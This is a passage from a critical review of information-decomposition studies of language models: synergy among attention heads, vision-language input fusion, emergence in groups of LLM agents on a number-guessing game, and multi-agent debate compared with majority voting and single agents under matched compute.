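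In all the models, the middle layers had the highest average scores and the early and late layers had the lowest. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues call the middle layers a synergistic core. They take the term from brain research, where the same method found redundancy mainly in sensory and motor regions and synergy in regions associated with complex thought.

In snapshots from the training of Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, the scores showed no pattern across layers at the earliest steps, and the peak in the middle layers emerged gradually. The architecture stayed the same throughout, so it cannot produce the peak by itself. But training changes nearly everything about a network's activity, and the snapshots don't show which change produces the peak or whether the model's abilities depend on it.

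### Damaging and training the core

To test whether the core affects behaviour, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues intervened in three ways. In the first, they deactivated heads or experts cumulatively, starting with the most synergistic, and compared this with five random orders. At each token, they measured how far the damaged model's predictions diverged from the intact model's. Both models received the intact model's text as context, so an early deviation could not cause later ones. In all four models tested, deactivating modules in order of synergy changed the predictions more than deactivating them in random order. The study presents this result as curves, without effect sizes.

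In the second experiment, they added random noise to the weights of the 25% most synergistic heads and tested the models on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems. This reduced accuracy substantially more than adding noise to random heads, and adding noise to the most redundant heads reduced it least. This result, too, appears only as a chart.

The third experiment trained parts of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, updated only the most synergistic half of the heads, the most redundant half or a random half. Each condition had five runs of 5,000 training steps. The effect sizes are Hedges' *g*, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within the groups:

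| Synergistic half compared with | Hedges' *g* on MATH after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Random half | about 1.4 |
| Redundant half | about 5.0 |

Both differences favour the synergistic half, but the evidence for the smaller one is weaker. With five runs per group, a *g* of 1.4 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0 to 2.8. If the spread was similar in all groups, the random half also beat the redundant half by a wide margin. Much of the larger effect would then come from the redundant heads being a poor choice for training, rather than from an advantage of the synergistic ones. The study also reports each run's best MATH score across six checkpoints, which raises all the scores and may favour conditions whose results fluctuate more.

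The three conditions did not differ significantly with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that supervised training encourages memorisation, which any part of the network can support, while reinforcement learning encourages generalisation. They take this contrast from earlier work and did not measure memorisation themselves.

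### Depth as an alternative explanation

Because synergy scores peak in the middle layers, all three experiments also compare middle layers with the rest of the network. If the synergy ranking followed depth exactly, the top quarter of heads in a 24-layer model would be every head in six middle layers. A random quarter would include only about a quarter of the heads in each layer, and many of the remaining heads there could compensate. The extra damage could therefore come from the heads' depth or their concentration in a few layers, rather than from their synergy.

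It is unclear how much damage to expect from depth alone. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues cite several studies that removed middle layers with little loss of performance, and argue that the tasks in those studies required little integration of information. Reasoning benchmarks such as MATH are more sensitive to these removals, according to earlier work that Zhang and colleagues cite. So on MATH, noise in the middle layers might do more harm even if it affected their least synergistic heads.

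A better control would compare synergistic and redundant heads within the same layer, or draw random sets with the same number of heads from each layer. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues report neither comparison, and their appendix contains only the prompts. Without such a control, the experiments are better evidence that the middle layers matter than that synergy matters.

### What the synergy scores measure

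Even a depth-matched result would not show whether the heads act jointly, because the high-scoring heads might just make larger contributions that add together, as in the sum system. Showing joint action would require comparing the interaction effects of high-scoring and low-scoring pairs.

Another problem is that the scores measure how well the heads predict their own next norms, while this question is about how well they predict the model's answer. Riedl and Rosas present the study as a main example of emergence, but they also require synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task.

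The norm also discards most of a head's output. The vectors (3, 4) and (−4, 3) both have a norm of 5, although they are perpendicular and could promote different words. Two heads may therefore exchange detailed information that can't be detected from their norms. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge this simplification and that they left out the MLP layers.

A more basic problem is that Zhang and colleagues' results are open to the artefact in the last row of the table of small systems, because they use the same public software for ΦID with MMI and a Gaussian estimator. Suppose two heads are unrelated, and each one's norm has a correlation of 0.5 with its own value one token earlier. Each head then carries 0.21 bits about its own next norm, and the pair scores 0.42 bits of synergy. The shared-parity system, whose information is joint, scores zero with these settings because a Gaussian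 estimator cannot detect XOR-like relationships.

It is less clear which rule the synergistic-core study used. Its methods section lists *I*<sub>min</sub>, but Riedl and Rosas say the study used MMI, and Rosas worked on both papers. The two rules give the same redundancy for independent coin tosses, so the concern applies either way. Heads in the middle layers could score highly because their activity is steady from token to token and unrelated to other heads' activity. One could test this by pairing a head's norms with another head's norms from a different prompt, which removes any interaction but keeps each head's own regularity. Neither study reports this comparison.

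Riedl and Rosas also point out that the study's claims cover only pairs of heads. The ΦID framework is not limited to pairs, and *An information-geometric formulation of distributed computation* (2026) defines synergy of orders three and four. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) computed three-way terms for attention heads in early layers of three models, including GPT-2 and BERT. Every term was negative, which the paper interprets as redundancy. This agrees with the synergistic-core study's finding that early layers are redundant, but it doesn't test that study's claim about middle layers.

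*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) tests joint action more directly by decomposing the effects of interventions on ten heads in GPT-2 small, all from the circuit for indirect object identification. Among the 45 pairs, the joint part exceeded the redundant part most, by about 0.193, for an induction head and a later head that helps suppress competing names. Pairs of heads with the same role, such as two that copy the right name to the output, were mostly redundant. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found that AND gates mostly combined different functions, while OR gates mostly combined similar ones. Nobody has yet shown that ΦID scores identify the same pairs.

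### The same measure during mathematical reasoning

Zhang and colleagues measured persistent synergy and redundancy while five models solved ten questions from GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. The models could write up to 2,048 tokens per answer. The researchers call the two terms "composition" and "preservation" scores, and subtract the scores themselves instead of their ranks. Heads with more composition than preservation were mostly in the interior of the network, but their position varied:

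| Model | Where composition-oriented heads were concentrated |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Early to middle layers |
| Qwen3-8B | Middle layers |
| Qwen3-14B | A broad range of early to middle layers |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Intermediate layers, alternating with preservation-oriented heads |
| Gemma 3 12B | A broad interior region, with much variation between layers |

The result also depended on which modules Zhang and colleagues measured. With one norm per MLP layer, composition in the main model increased gradually towards the later intermediate layers. Adding the attention output to each layer's norm produced a clearer peak. Zhang and colleagues treat these profiles as variations on one pattern, which is reasonable if the claim is only that the outermost layers differ from the rest. The profiles are weaker evidence that every model has a single core in the middle.

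Zhang and colleagues removed heads in three orders, excluding those in the first and last layers. Accuracy on GSM8K fell fastest when they started with the composition-oriented heads, more slowly with random heads, and slowest with the preservation-oriented heads. Excluding the first and last layers reduces the problem of depth, but the random heads still came from all the other layers.

The researchers also tested what the middle layers represent, without using ΦID. A sequence such as "cat dog dog cat" follows the same rule as "oil pig pig oil". They trained a classifier to recognise such rules from what one layer adds to the running total, then tested it on sequences from a different vocabulary. It transferred best in the middle layers, where a similar classifier was less accurate at identifying individual words. These results are better evidence than the synergy scores that middle layers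 handle abstract relations. They also strengthen the alternative explanation for the ablations, since layers that handle abstract relations would matter for reasoning regardless of how synergistic their heads are.

### Reasoning steps as modules

*Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Zhang and Dutta, 2026) treats the written steps of an answer as the sources and the final answer as the target. If one step computes 3*x*, the next computes 2*y*, and the answer is 3*x* + 2*y*, the two steps provide mainly synergistic information. Adding random errors to either step reduced the synergy.

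Halder and colleagues mainly wanted to detect repetitive steps. For each problem, a language model generated up to 50 versions with different numbers but the same steps. They converted the steps and answers into numerical representations, sorted these into ten clusters and applied the BROJA measure. A step counts as repetitive if its redundancy with the earlier steps exceeds 1.25 times the larger of its unique and synergistic information. On a benchmark with labelled redundant steps, a threshold on this kind of score was 61.9% accurate, compared with 51.6% for a measure of text similarity and 48.4% for an earlier information measure.

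The improvement is modest, and the estimates behind it are unreliable. Two sources and a target with ten clusters each have 1,000 possible combinations, far too many to estimate from 50 samples, so sampling bias probably inflates the synergy. Halder and colleagues also report that the number of repetitive steps in an answer correlates with its length, at 0.73 to 0.95 on GSM8K. Part of this correlation comes from the definition of their index, which counts repetitive steps, and longer answers have more steps to count.

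### Combining images and text

In models that accept images and text, the two inputs are a natural pair of sources for information decomposition. In *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026) decomposed the information that these inputs carry about a model's answers to multiple-choice questions. They tested 26 models with 0.5 to 90 billion parameters on four datasets. To estimate what one input provides alone, they replaced the other with noise that had similar statistics, so some of the spoofing that affects ablations may occur here too.

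Information unique to the image and redundant information were consistently small. Synergy was high on a general test of visual reasoning and on a test of whether objects appear in a picture. It was lower on a medical dataset and a second test for hallucinations, where more of the information was unique to the text. Accuracy on these last two was typically 20–30% lower, and Xiu and colleagues suggest that combining the inputs cannot make up for missing knowledge.

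They also followed the training of LLaVA-1.5. The first stage trains only the connection between the image encoder and the language model, and the second also trains the language model on instructions about images. Synergy developed mainly in the second stage. Because the target is the model's answer, this measure is closer to measuring joint production of a behaviour than a score based on norms is. It shows that a model combines its inputs, but not which heads combine them.

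In *MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads*, Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026) look for "synergy heads" in multimodal language models. They replaced the image, the text or both with noise and measured how much the direction of each head's output changed. They set aside heads with little effect, classified those with a strong preference for one input as visual or language heads, and called the rest synergy heads. They concede that their synergy value "is not the true synergy measure", and the classification relies mainly on how evenly each head depends on the two inputs. A head that merely adds image and text information could therefore count as a synergy head.

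When a model mentioned objects that were not in the picture, the balance between image and text information in these heads had shifted. Reducing the share of image information could cause such errors in correct answers, and increasing it could remove them. When Qin and colleagues adjusted the balance while the model was writing, the share of captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 51.0% to 36.9% in LLaVA-1.5-7B, but only from 25.0% to 23.1% in Qwen2-VL-7B. The balance thus affects what the model writes, regardless of whether the heads integrate the two inputs or only add them.

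## Synergy between language-model agents

The ΦID studies reduced each attention head's long output vector to one norm per token. Agents in a group output votes, messages or numbers, which an analyst can study directly. Riedl gave groups of agents a number-guessing task and tested whether their guesses jointly provided synergistic information about what the group did next.

The tests build on a theory of emergence that Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) set out in *Reconciling emergences*. In this theory, a macro signal V is a variable computed from the present states of all the parts of a system. V is emergent if it carries information about the system's future that no single part's present state carries. Rosas and colleagues prove that a system can have such a signal if and only if its parts' present states carry synergistic information about their joint future.

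They call this causal emergence, but *Greater than the parts* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2021) explains that a score calculated from passive observation generally supports only claims about prediction.

### Three tests

Riedl's first test measures synergy between two agents, A and B, about their own next outputs:

$$I(A_t,B_t;\,A_{t+1},B_{t+1}) = R + U_A + U_B + S$$

The group's score is the median of S over all pairs. Unlike the Syn→Syn score for attention heads, S also includes joint information that ends up in a single module. The test needs no macro signal, but it misses anything that depends on three or more agents.

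The second test is the practical criterion of Rosas and colleagues. It takes the macro signal's information about its own future and subtracts what each of the *n* agents carries about that future:

$$\Psi = I(V_t;V_{t+1}) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(X_{i,t};V_{t+1})$$

Here $X_{i,t}$ is the output of agent *i* in round *t*. V is computed from the agents' outputs, so those outputs together contain all the information in V about its own future. If V contains more of this information than the sum of the amounts in each agent's output, some of it must be available only from several outputs together.

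Riedl's third test compares three agents with the most informative pair among them:

$$G_3 = I(A_t,B_t,C_t;\,V_{t+1}) - \max\big(I(A_t,B_t;V_{t+1}),\,I(A_t,C_t;V_{t+1}),\,I(B_t,C_t;V_{t+1})\big)$$

Adding a third agent can't reduce the information, so this gain is never negative when the probabilities are known. However, a positive gain doesn't prove that the agents interact. Suppose three agents each hold an independent fair random bit, and V is the sum of the bits. All three together carry 1.81 bits of information about V and any two carry 0.81, so the gain is 1 bit even though the agents' outputs are simply added.

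Three of the small systems from the discussion of ΦID show how the first two tests behave. In the shared-parity system, the only information that carries over to the next round is whether the two bits differ. In the shared-bit system, both agents keep a copy of the same coin toss, while in the separate-bits system, each agent keeps the result of its own toss. The table gives the scores in bits, using MMI or *I*_min for the pairwise synergy.

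| System | Macro signal | Pairwise synergy | Practical criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared parity | Whether A and B differ | 1 | 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 |
| Shared bit | A + B | 0 | 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 |
| Separate bits | A + B | 1 | 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 |

The shared bit scores below zero because the criterion subtracts the same information twice. Ten agents with the same bit would score 1 − 10 = −9, a score low enough to hide a lot of synergy. Rosas and colleagues therefore treat a positive score as sufficient evidence of emergence and a negative one as inconclusive.

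Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, correct for this by adding back the information that all the parts share:

$$\Psi' = \Psi + (n-1)\,R_{all}$$

They tested the correction on recordings of six schools of ten fish, with the centre of the school as the macro signal. The average score rose from −0.01 to 0.98. In a simulated flock that circles in a rigid formation, it rose from −1.39 to 0.66. Riedl's experiment used the uncorrected criterion, so redundancy between agents may have hidden some synergy there.

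### Two agents who never interact

The criterion can be positive even when agents never communicate. Suppose two agents each toss their own fair coin before each run and repeat the result in every round, without receiving anything from each other. Across many runs, this is the same as the sum system, in which the total has an entropy of 1.5 bits and each agent's bit provides 0.5 bits of information about it. Because the total stays the same throughout a run, its present value provides all 1.5 bits of information about its next value. The criterion therefore gives 0.5 bits.

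The score correctly reflects that an observer needs both bits to predict the total. But it is misleading as evidence of a collective, because each agent would behave exactly the same if the other did not exist. Correcting for redundancy makes the score more misleading by raising it to 1 bit, because MMI, the redundancy measure Sas and colleagues used, treats the two agents as sharing 0.5 bits about the sum.

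Defining redundancy with BROJA does not consistently solve the problem. Under BROJA, there is no synergy between the agents about their own next outputs, but there is 1 bit about the sum of those outputs. This example also limits the proof that a positive score implies emergence, because Rosas and colleagues assume that computing a new variable from the target cannot create synergy, and BROJA violates that assumption here.

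Within one run of the warning case, nothing varies, so every term is zero. But the problem returns if the agents occasionally change their outputs. Suppose each agent independently flips its bit with 10% probability each round. Over a long run, the criterion gives 0.691 − 0.266 − 0.266 = 0.16 bits. The result is the same if they flip 90% of the time, so a tendency to alternate has the same effect as a tendency to persist.

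### What shuffling removes

A score above zero is therefore not enough and has to be compared with a null model. One way to build a null model is to shuffle the recorded outputs many times and recalculate the score each time. A group's p-value is then the share of shuffled versions that score at least as high as the original. The meaning of a low p-value depends on which patterns the shuffling removed.

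The last column of this table gives the expected score after shuffling for the two agents that flip their bits 10% of the time. Their score before shuffling is 0.16 bits.

| Shuffle | What it keeps | What it removes | Score after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap outputs between agents within each round | The group's total in every round | Each agent's identity over time | 0.16 |
| Shift each agent's outputs by a different number of rounds | Each agent's own habits | Alignment between agents | 0.16 |
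| Rearrange blocks of two rounds, for all agents together | Which outputs occurred together, and the order within each block | The order of the blocks | 0.05 |

These agents' score is not unusual when tested by swapping identities or by shifting the agents separately. Rearranging blocks leaves 0.11 bits unexplained because it disrupts each agent's own patterns of behavior. Under that test, even two agents that never interact would appear to have a joint effect.

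This matters for Riedl's results because the paper describes its time shuffle in two ways. According to the main text, the shuffle preserves each agent's own dynamics and disrupts the alignment between agents, but according to the appendix, it rearranges blocks of rounds jointly for all agents. If the appendix is accurate, a group could score higher than the null model because of individual habits alone.

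As further precautions, Riedl removed each agent's linear trend over time before calculating the scores, and simulated agents that follow a fixed search rule to analyse only how the real agents departed from them. Both precautions reduce the problem, but an agent can have habits that fit neither a linear trend nor the simulated rule.

### Ten agents and a hidden number

In Riedl's game, each agent guesses a whole number from 0 to 50 without knowing the group's size. It sees only its own earlier guesses and whether the group's total was above or below a hidden target. If ten agents all followed the same rule, their guesses would be identical and would always add up to a multiple of ten, so they could never reach a target such as 137. The game comes from research on people, who can solve it reliably by taking on complementary roles.

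Riedl first ran 7,150 games with groups of 3 to 15 agents. Each additional agent lowered the odds of success by about 8%. The main experiment used groups of ten, all running GPT-4.1, with 200 groups in each of three conditions:

- **Plain.** The prompt explains the game and tells each agent to guess the midpoint of the range that remains.
- **Persona.** Each agent also receives a short biography, such as that of a Serbian quantum-computing engineer who likes classical music.
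- **Think about others.** Each agent receives a biography and an instruction to consider what the others might guess and adjust its own guess to complement theirs.

Riedl subtracted an equal share of the target from each guess. The macro signal was the group's error, the difference between its total and the target. Riedl reduced both variables to two bins because a single game provides few rounds for estimating probabilities.

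| Result for GPT-4.1 | Plain | Persona | Think about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical criterion above the null model | *p* = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | *p* = 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | *p* = 0.02 |
| Share of groups with significant pairwise synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Information from three agents above the null model | *p* = 0.97 | *p* = 0.85 | *p* = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Gain of three agents over the best pair | Slightly positive, *p* = 0.026 | Near zero | Near zero |

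The p-values in the table come from tests across all groups in a condition, after linear trends were removed. Together, the results are evidence that the groups' guesses had more structure than the shuffled versions. It is harder to establish how much of that structure is synergy between agents.

### A small shift in many groups

About 3.5% of individual groups had a p-value below 0.05 on the practical criterion, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. Yet a test combining the p-values of all 600 groups gave *p* < 10⁻¹⁶, and the result was just as strong within each condition. Both findings can hold if many groups score slightly above their shuffled versions but few stand out. A weak joint effect could cause this shift, but so could a small flaw in the null model, such as the loss of individual habits, because it would push many groups' scores in the same direction.

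The shift is also modest. Riedl corrected each score by subtracting the median score of the group's shuffled versions. With linear trends removed, the median corrected score was 0.07, and at least a quarter of the groups were below zero.

Some corrected scores also reached almost 4.9. With two bins, the group's error has an entropy of at most 1 bit, so the criterion can't exceed 1 bit. Corrected scores this high are possible only if the shuffled versions scored far below zero. A corrected score can therefore be positive even when the original score is negative, but the proof of emergence covers only positive original scores.

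Game length is another difficulty, because a game ends when the group succeeds and unsuccessful groups therefore leave longer records. When Riedl used only the first 15 rounds, the combined test remained significant in the plain and "think about others" conditions and was borderline with personas alone (*p* = 0.059). With only the first ten rounds, it was significant only in the "think about others" condition (*p* = 0.028). Shorter records make a real effect harder to detect, so these results don't show that synergy was absent early on.

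Pairwise synergy was more common, and was significant in 32% of groups tested individually. With a different definition of redundancy and another correction for small samples, the share was still 20%, far above the 5% expected by chance. This makes it the strongest result for individual groups. But the warning case applies here too, because two unrelated agents with persistent habits have high pairwise synergy under *I*_min, Riedl's main definition of redundancy.

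The ranking of the conditions also depends on the analysis. With three bins instead of two, the p-values for pairwise synergy were:

| What Riedl removed first | Plain | Persona | Think about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear trends | 0.0004 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.991 |
| The behaviour of simulated agents with a fixed search rule | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.025 |

Riedl regards the simulated agents as the stricter baseline and concludes that only the "think about others" condition shows coordination beyond what independent agents would produce. This preference is reasonable because the simulated agents follow the same feedback without coordinating. But the ranking of the prompts reverses when the baseline changes, so the measure is weak evidence about which prompt produces more synergy.

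### What the prompt changed

The conditions differed most clearly in how much information three agents' guesses provide about the group's next error. This was indistinguishable from the null model in the plain and persona conditions, but clearly above it when agents were also instructed to think about the others. Riedl assigned the prompts at random, so the added instruction very probably caused the increase.

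The change is not necessarily an increase in synergy, because the information from three agents also includes what each carries separately and what they all share. The near-zero gain over the best pair suggests that the third agent mostly repeated information already available from the other two. Riedl's explanation is that agents given only a common signal can align with it more easily than they can build combinations of three or more, which would be fragile.

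Riedl also used regression models to test whether some agents in a group consistently guessed higher than others or changed their guesses at a different rate. More groups showed such differences with personas than without, and still more did when agents thought about others. The choice of personas had no detectable effect on a group's synergy or success.

Riedl concludes that prompts can turn a collection of agents into an integrated collective with complementary roles. The evidence that agents have roles and align with the group's error supports part of this conclusion. The evidence that the roles complement one another is weaker, because agents can differ consistently without compensating for each other's guesses.

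### Synergy and success

The GPT-4.1 groups' success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Riedl therefore examined whether groups with more synergy were more likely to succeed. Riedl measured synergy and redundancy over only the first ten rounds, so that long, unsuccessful games would not distort the comparison. About 23% of groups had finished by then, and Riedl reweighted the rest to compensate.

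Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success alone, but their combination did (β = 0.24, *p* = 0.014). An increase of one unit in redundancy multiplies the effect of synergy on the odds of success by *e*^0.24, or about 1.27. Riedl interprets this to mean that redundancy keeps the agents aligned on the goal while synergy lets them contribute different things. This fits research on human teams, but the finding is a correlation. Riedl randomised the prompts but not the synergy, and although the analysis controlled for the difficulty of the target, some other property of a group could have raised both its synergy and redundancy scores and its chance of success.

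A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable, tested the link between synergy and success more directly. It estimated that the "think about others" prompt raised success by 0.034 through its effect on synergy (95% interval from just below 0 to 0.07, *p* = 0.053). The main text calls this result marginal, while the appendix calls it significant. It is also hard to reconcile with the pairwise test over full games, which found significant synergy least often under this prompt.

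### Four other models

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models and 100 groups per condition. The last two columns give p-values from tests that combine all the groups of a model.

| Model | Success: plain, persona, think about others | Practical criterion | Gain of three agents over the best pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11%, 14%, 5.5% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 53%, 59%, 61% | 0.015 | < 0.001 |
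| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60%, 75%, 71% | 0.662 | < 0.001 |
| Qwen3 | 51%, 71%, 58% | 0.0002 | < 0.001 |

Pairwise synergy was significant in all four models by the same kind of test. The practical criterion was significant in only two, although a different test across groups found clear effects for Gemini in two of the three conditions. The gain of three agents was significant in the three larger models, but not in most GPT-4.1 groups. Riedl and Rosas later summarised where the synergy occurs as "Agent pairs, not triplets", which fits GPT-4.1 but not the three larger models.

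Personas raised the success rate in every model. Adding the instruction to think about others lowered it again in three of the four, so the instruction doesn't reliably help a group solve the task, even if it changes the structure of the guesses. Having distinct agents is not enough for success either. In every condition, at least 80% of Llama-3.1-8B groups had significant differences between agents, yet most of them kept swinging between totals that were too high and too low.

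Qwen3 agents sometimes reasoned in circles when a guess of 8 had been too low and 9 too high, without recognising that the others' guesses had changed in the meantime. Riedl added an instruction to the prompt for agents to repeat their last guess if they re-evaluated it more than once, so the Qwen3 results are not strictly comparable with the others.

### Which target matters

Riedl notes that the experiment covers a single task, chosen because it rewards complementary behaviour, and doesn't test whether a group outperforms one agent. Riedl also warns against treating synergy as a sign of sophisticated cognition, since simple systems can have it.

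The later paper with Rosas presents the same experiment as evidence that emergence in groups of agents can be detected, located and controlled. The practical criterion meets that paper's requirement that synergy concern outcomes that matter for the task, because its target is the group's error, but the pairwise test does not, because its target is the agents' own next guesses. The evidence in individual groups is therefore weaker for the more relevant target, at 3.5% for the practical criterion compared with 32% for the pairwise test.

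Replaying the "too high" and "too low" messages from one group's game to ten new agents with the same prompts could separate interaction from habit better than shuffling does. The new agents would still share feedback and keep their individual habits, but their guesses could not influence one another. If they showed as much synergy as the original group, the synergy would not be evidence of interaction between the agents.

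## Removing agents and messages, and comparing the group with its members

When several agents outperform one, researchers often conclude that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts, as Riedl and Rosas observe. But a group can score higher than any of its members even if they never exchange a message. Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question independently, each is right 70% of the time, and the majority decides. The group is right if all three agents are right or if exactly two are:

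$$0.7^3 + 3\times 0.7^2\times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784$$

The factor is 3 because any of the three agents could be the wrong one. The group is right 78.4% of the time, and five such agents would reach 83.7%. The vote combines the answers by the two-out-of-three rule, but no agent's answer depends on another's, so running one agent three times and taking the majority answer would work just as well.

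The gain also depends on the agents making different mistakes. If all three always give the same answer, the group stays at 70%. Voting lowers the score to 35.2% if the agents make mistakes independently but each is right only 40% of the time.

### Three comparisons

A claim that agents achieve something by interacting has to survive three comparisons, each of which addresses a different explanation for the group's score.

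| Compare the group with | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Its best member working alone | One strong agent accounts for the result |
| The same agents without messages, followed by a vote | Collecting several answers accounts for it |
| One agent with the same computing budget | The extra computation accounts for it |

When agents differ in ability, the group should be compared with its best member as well as its average member. If one agent is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%, a majority vote of their independent answers is right 79.2% of the time, which is better than the average member (70%) but worse than the best. The researcher has to identify the best member on questions separate from those used in the comparison, because if five agents all have a true accuracy of 70%, the top scorer on any 100 questions will get about 75 right by luck.

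The result of comparing a group with a single agent depends on what information that agent receives. Suppose three agents each hold one random bit and must decide whether the number of 1s is odd. Each agent alone is right half the time. A majority vote without communication is right in at most six of the eight possible cases, which happens if each agent answers "odd" when its bit is 0 and "even" when it is 1. If the agents exchange their bits, they are always right, but so is a single agent that receives all three. This group needs communication to be right every time, even though dividing the information among agents has no benefit here.

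Equal budgets are also harder to arrange than they seem, because agents in a discussion have to read one another's messages. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, calculates how many separate answers cost as many tokens as a discussion among *K* agents over *T* rounds, if each agent reads the others' latest messages:

$$k = KT + (T-1)\,K(K-1)\,r$$

Here *r* is the length of an answer as a share of the prompt and answer together. With five agents, three rounds and *r* = 0.5, the discussion uses as many resources as 35 separate answers, so comparing it with a vote among five is unequal. The paper also notes that the budgets need not match exactly. Communication helps if the group beats a baseline that used at least as many resources, and a baseline that did at least as well with no more resources than the group is enough to show that it doesn't.

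### Debate compared with voting

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated the benefit of having several agents from that of letting them interact. Five copies of a small language model answered questions from seven benchmarks, on subjects from arithmetic to medicine. In the debates, the copies read one another's answers and answered again, for two, three or five rounds, before a final vote. The researchers also counted the votes before any debate. The table gives the average accuracy, using the best of nine debate formats for each model's debate result.

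| Model | One agent | Five agents, debate | Five agents, vote only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

On average, debate beat a single agent, and voting without debate did better than both. For Qwen, voting's advantage over debate came entirely from the two mathematics benchmarks. On the other five, this debate format averaged 70.3% and voting 69.1%. In arithmetic, voting was right 99% of the time, but after five rounds in which every agent read all the others' answers, accuracy fell to 67%, below the single agent's 81%.

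Comparisons with larger votes give similar results. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), three agents debated for three rounds and were compared with a vote over nine independent answers from the same model. Across 23 models, debate beat a single agent by 3.3 to 6.6 percentage points on three of four tasks. It had no detectable advantage over the vote on any task, and on common-sense questions it was 2.3 points behind. The debates corrected more answers than they spoiled, but voting gained as much without any exchange between agents. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) set the same compute limit for both methods and found debate slightly ahead on average, because its many wins and losses mostly cancelled out.

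Tasks such as summarising a news article have no fixed answers to vote on, so Choi and colleagues compared debate with the best single agent. On a measure of the words a summary shares with a reference text, the best single agent scored 0.276, and the best agent after three rounds of debate scored 0.283. On a related measure that accounts for word order, the score fell from 0.187 to 0.185 after debate. Teams can also underperform their own expert, according to work by Pappu and colleagues cited in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026).

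### Why a debate may add nothing

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a model in which agents only count answers. An agent's belief works like an urn of balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The agent draws a ball to choose its answer, puts it back, and adds a ball for every answer it reads. Suppose the urn contains 7 balls for the right answer and 3 for a wrong one, and the agent reads the answer of one peer with the same belief. The peer is right with probability 0.7, so the expected share of balls for the right answer becomes

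$$0.7\times\frac{8}{11} + 0.3\times\frac{7}{11} = 0.7$$

A single debate may push the agent towards the right or wrong answer, but on average its belief does not change, which makes the process a martingale. In the experiments, the five agents' average accuracy before the final vote indeed barely changed from round to round.

The final vote can still get worse, because the agents become more alike. If four agents adopt the fifth one's answer, all five votes reflect one agent's judgment. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi measured this in debates among five copies of Llama-3.1-8B on a set of difficult exam questions. After debating, all five agents agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% when they answered independently.

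The main reason to expect debate to work is that a good argument might persuade more than a bad one, and the urn model leaves this out. Hu and colleagues also treat debate as Bayesian inference, but they prove that it converges on the truth from a correct starting point. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses the contrast between the two results. The proofs start from different assumptions, so only experiments can show which describes real agents better.

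In one experiment, Choi and colleagues stopped agents from changing their answers once they had answered correctly. On formal logic, this raised accuracy after five rounds from 50% to 68%. The gain does not necessarily show that debate has untapped potential, because the rule relies on the answer key and would help even agents that learn nothing from one another. An agent that guessed at random among four options at the start and again in each of five rounds would guess correctly at least once 82% of the time.

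### One agent with the same budget

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared single agents with five kinds of team on questions that required combining several facts. The teams included debaters, specialists with different roles, and chains of agents that each solved one step. Single agents and teams received the same number of thinking tokens, which a model uses for intermediate reasoning. With 100 thinking tokens, too few for useful reasoning, debating teams averaged 37% and single agents 29%. With 500, debating teams averaged 38% and single agents 39%. With 500 or more tokens, the single agent was always either the best system or statistically tied with the best.

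The result is less clear-cut for two reasons. Tran and Kiela count two systems as tied if their confidence intervals overlap, which can happen even when the difference between them is statistically significant. Google's Gemini models also did not reliably use their budget. A single agent produced much less visible reasoning than the budget allowed, and teams produced more than a single agent because they called the model several times.

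Tran and Kiela also offer a theoretical reason to favour one agent. If agents write their messages *M* from a context *C*, the messages cannot contain more information about the right answer *Y* than the context does:

$$I(Y;M) \le I(Y;C)$$

A single agent that makes perfect use of the whole context can therefore do at least as well as any team working from the messages. Real models overlook things in long or cluttered contexts, and Tran and Kiela expect teams to become competitive with single agents in those cases. The inequality also doesn't account for the work needed to use the information. The text of a mathematics problem determines its answer, but a model may still need many attempts to find it.

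Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine published studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single answer from one agent and the study also reported a vote over several answers. In 53 of them, the team did not beat the vote. Across all comparisons with voting or budget-matched opponents, teams scored on average 4.2 percentage points lower than those opponents. Six of the nine studies were designed as sceptical audits, so these figures do not describe the whole field.

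*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg et al., 2026) reports the most favourable results for teams. It tests 34 configurations of voting, self-correction, debate and layered teams, using up to 20 times the compute of one reasoned answer. The benefit of voting levelled off earlier, while multi-agent methods kept improving, especially on harder tasks. The audit includes two of the paper's comparisons, in which the team led by an average of 2 points with similar compute. Interaction may therefore become worthwhile once further votes stop helping, but the lead is small.

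### Tasks that can be divided

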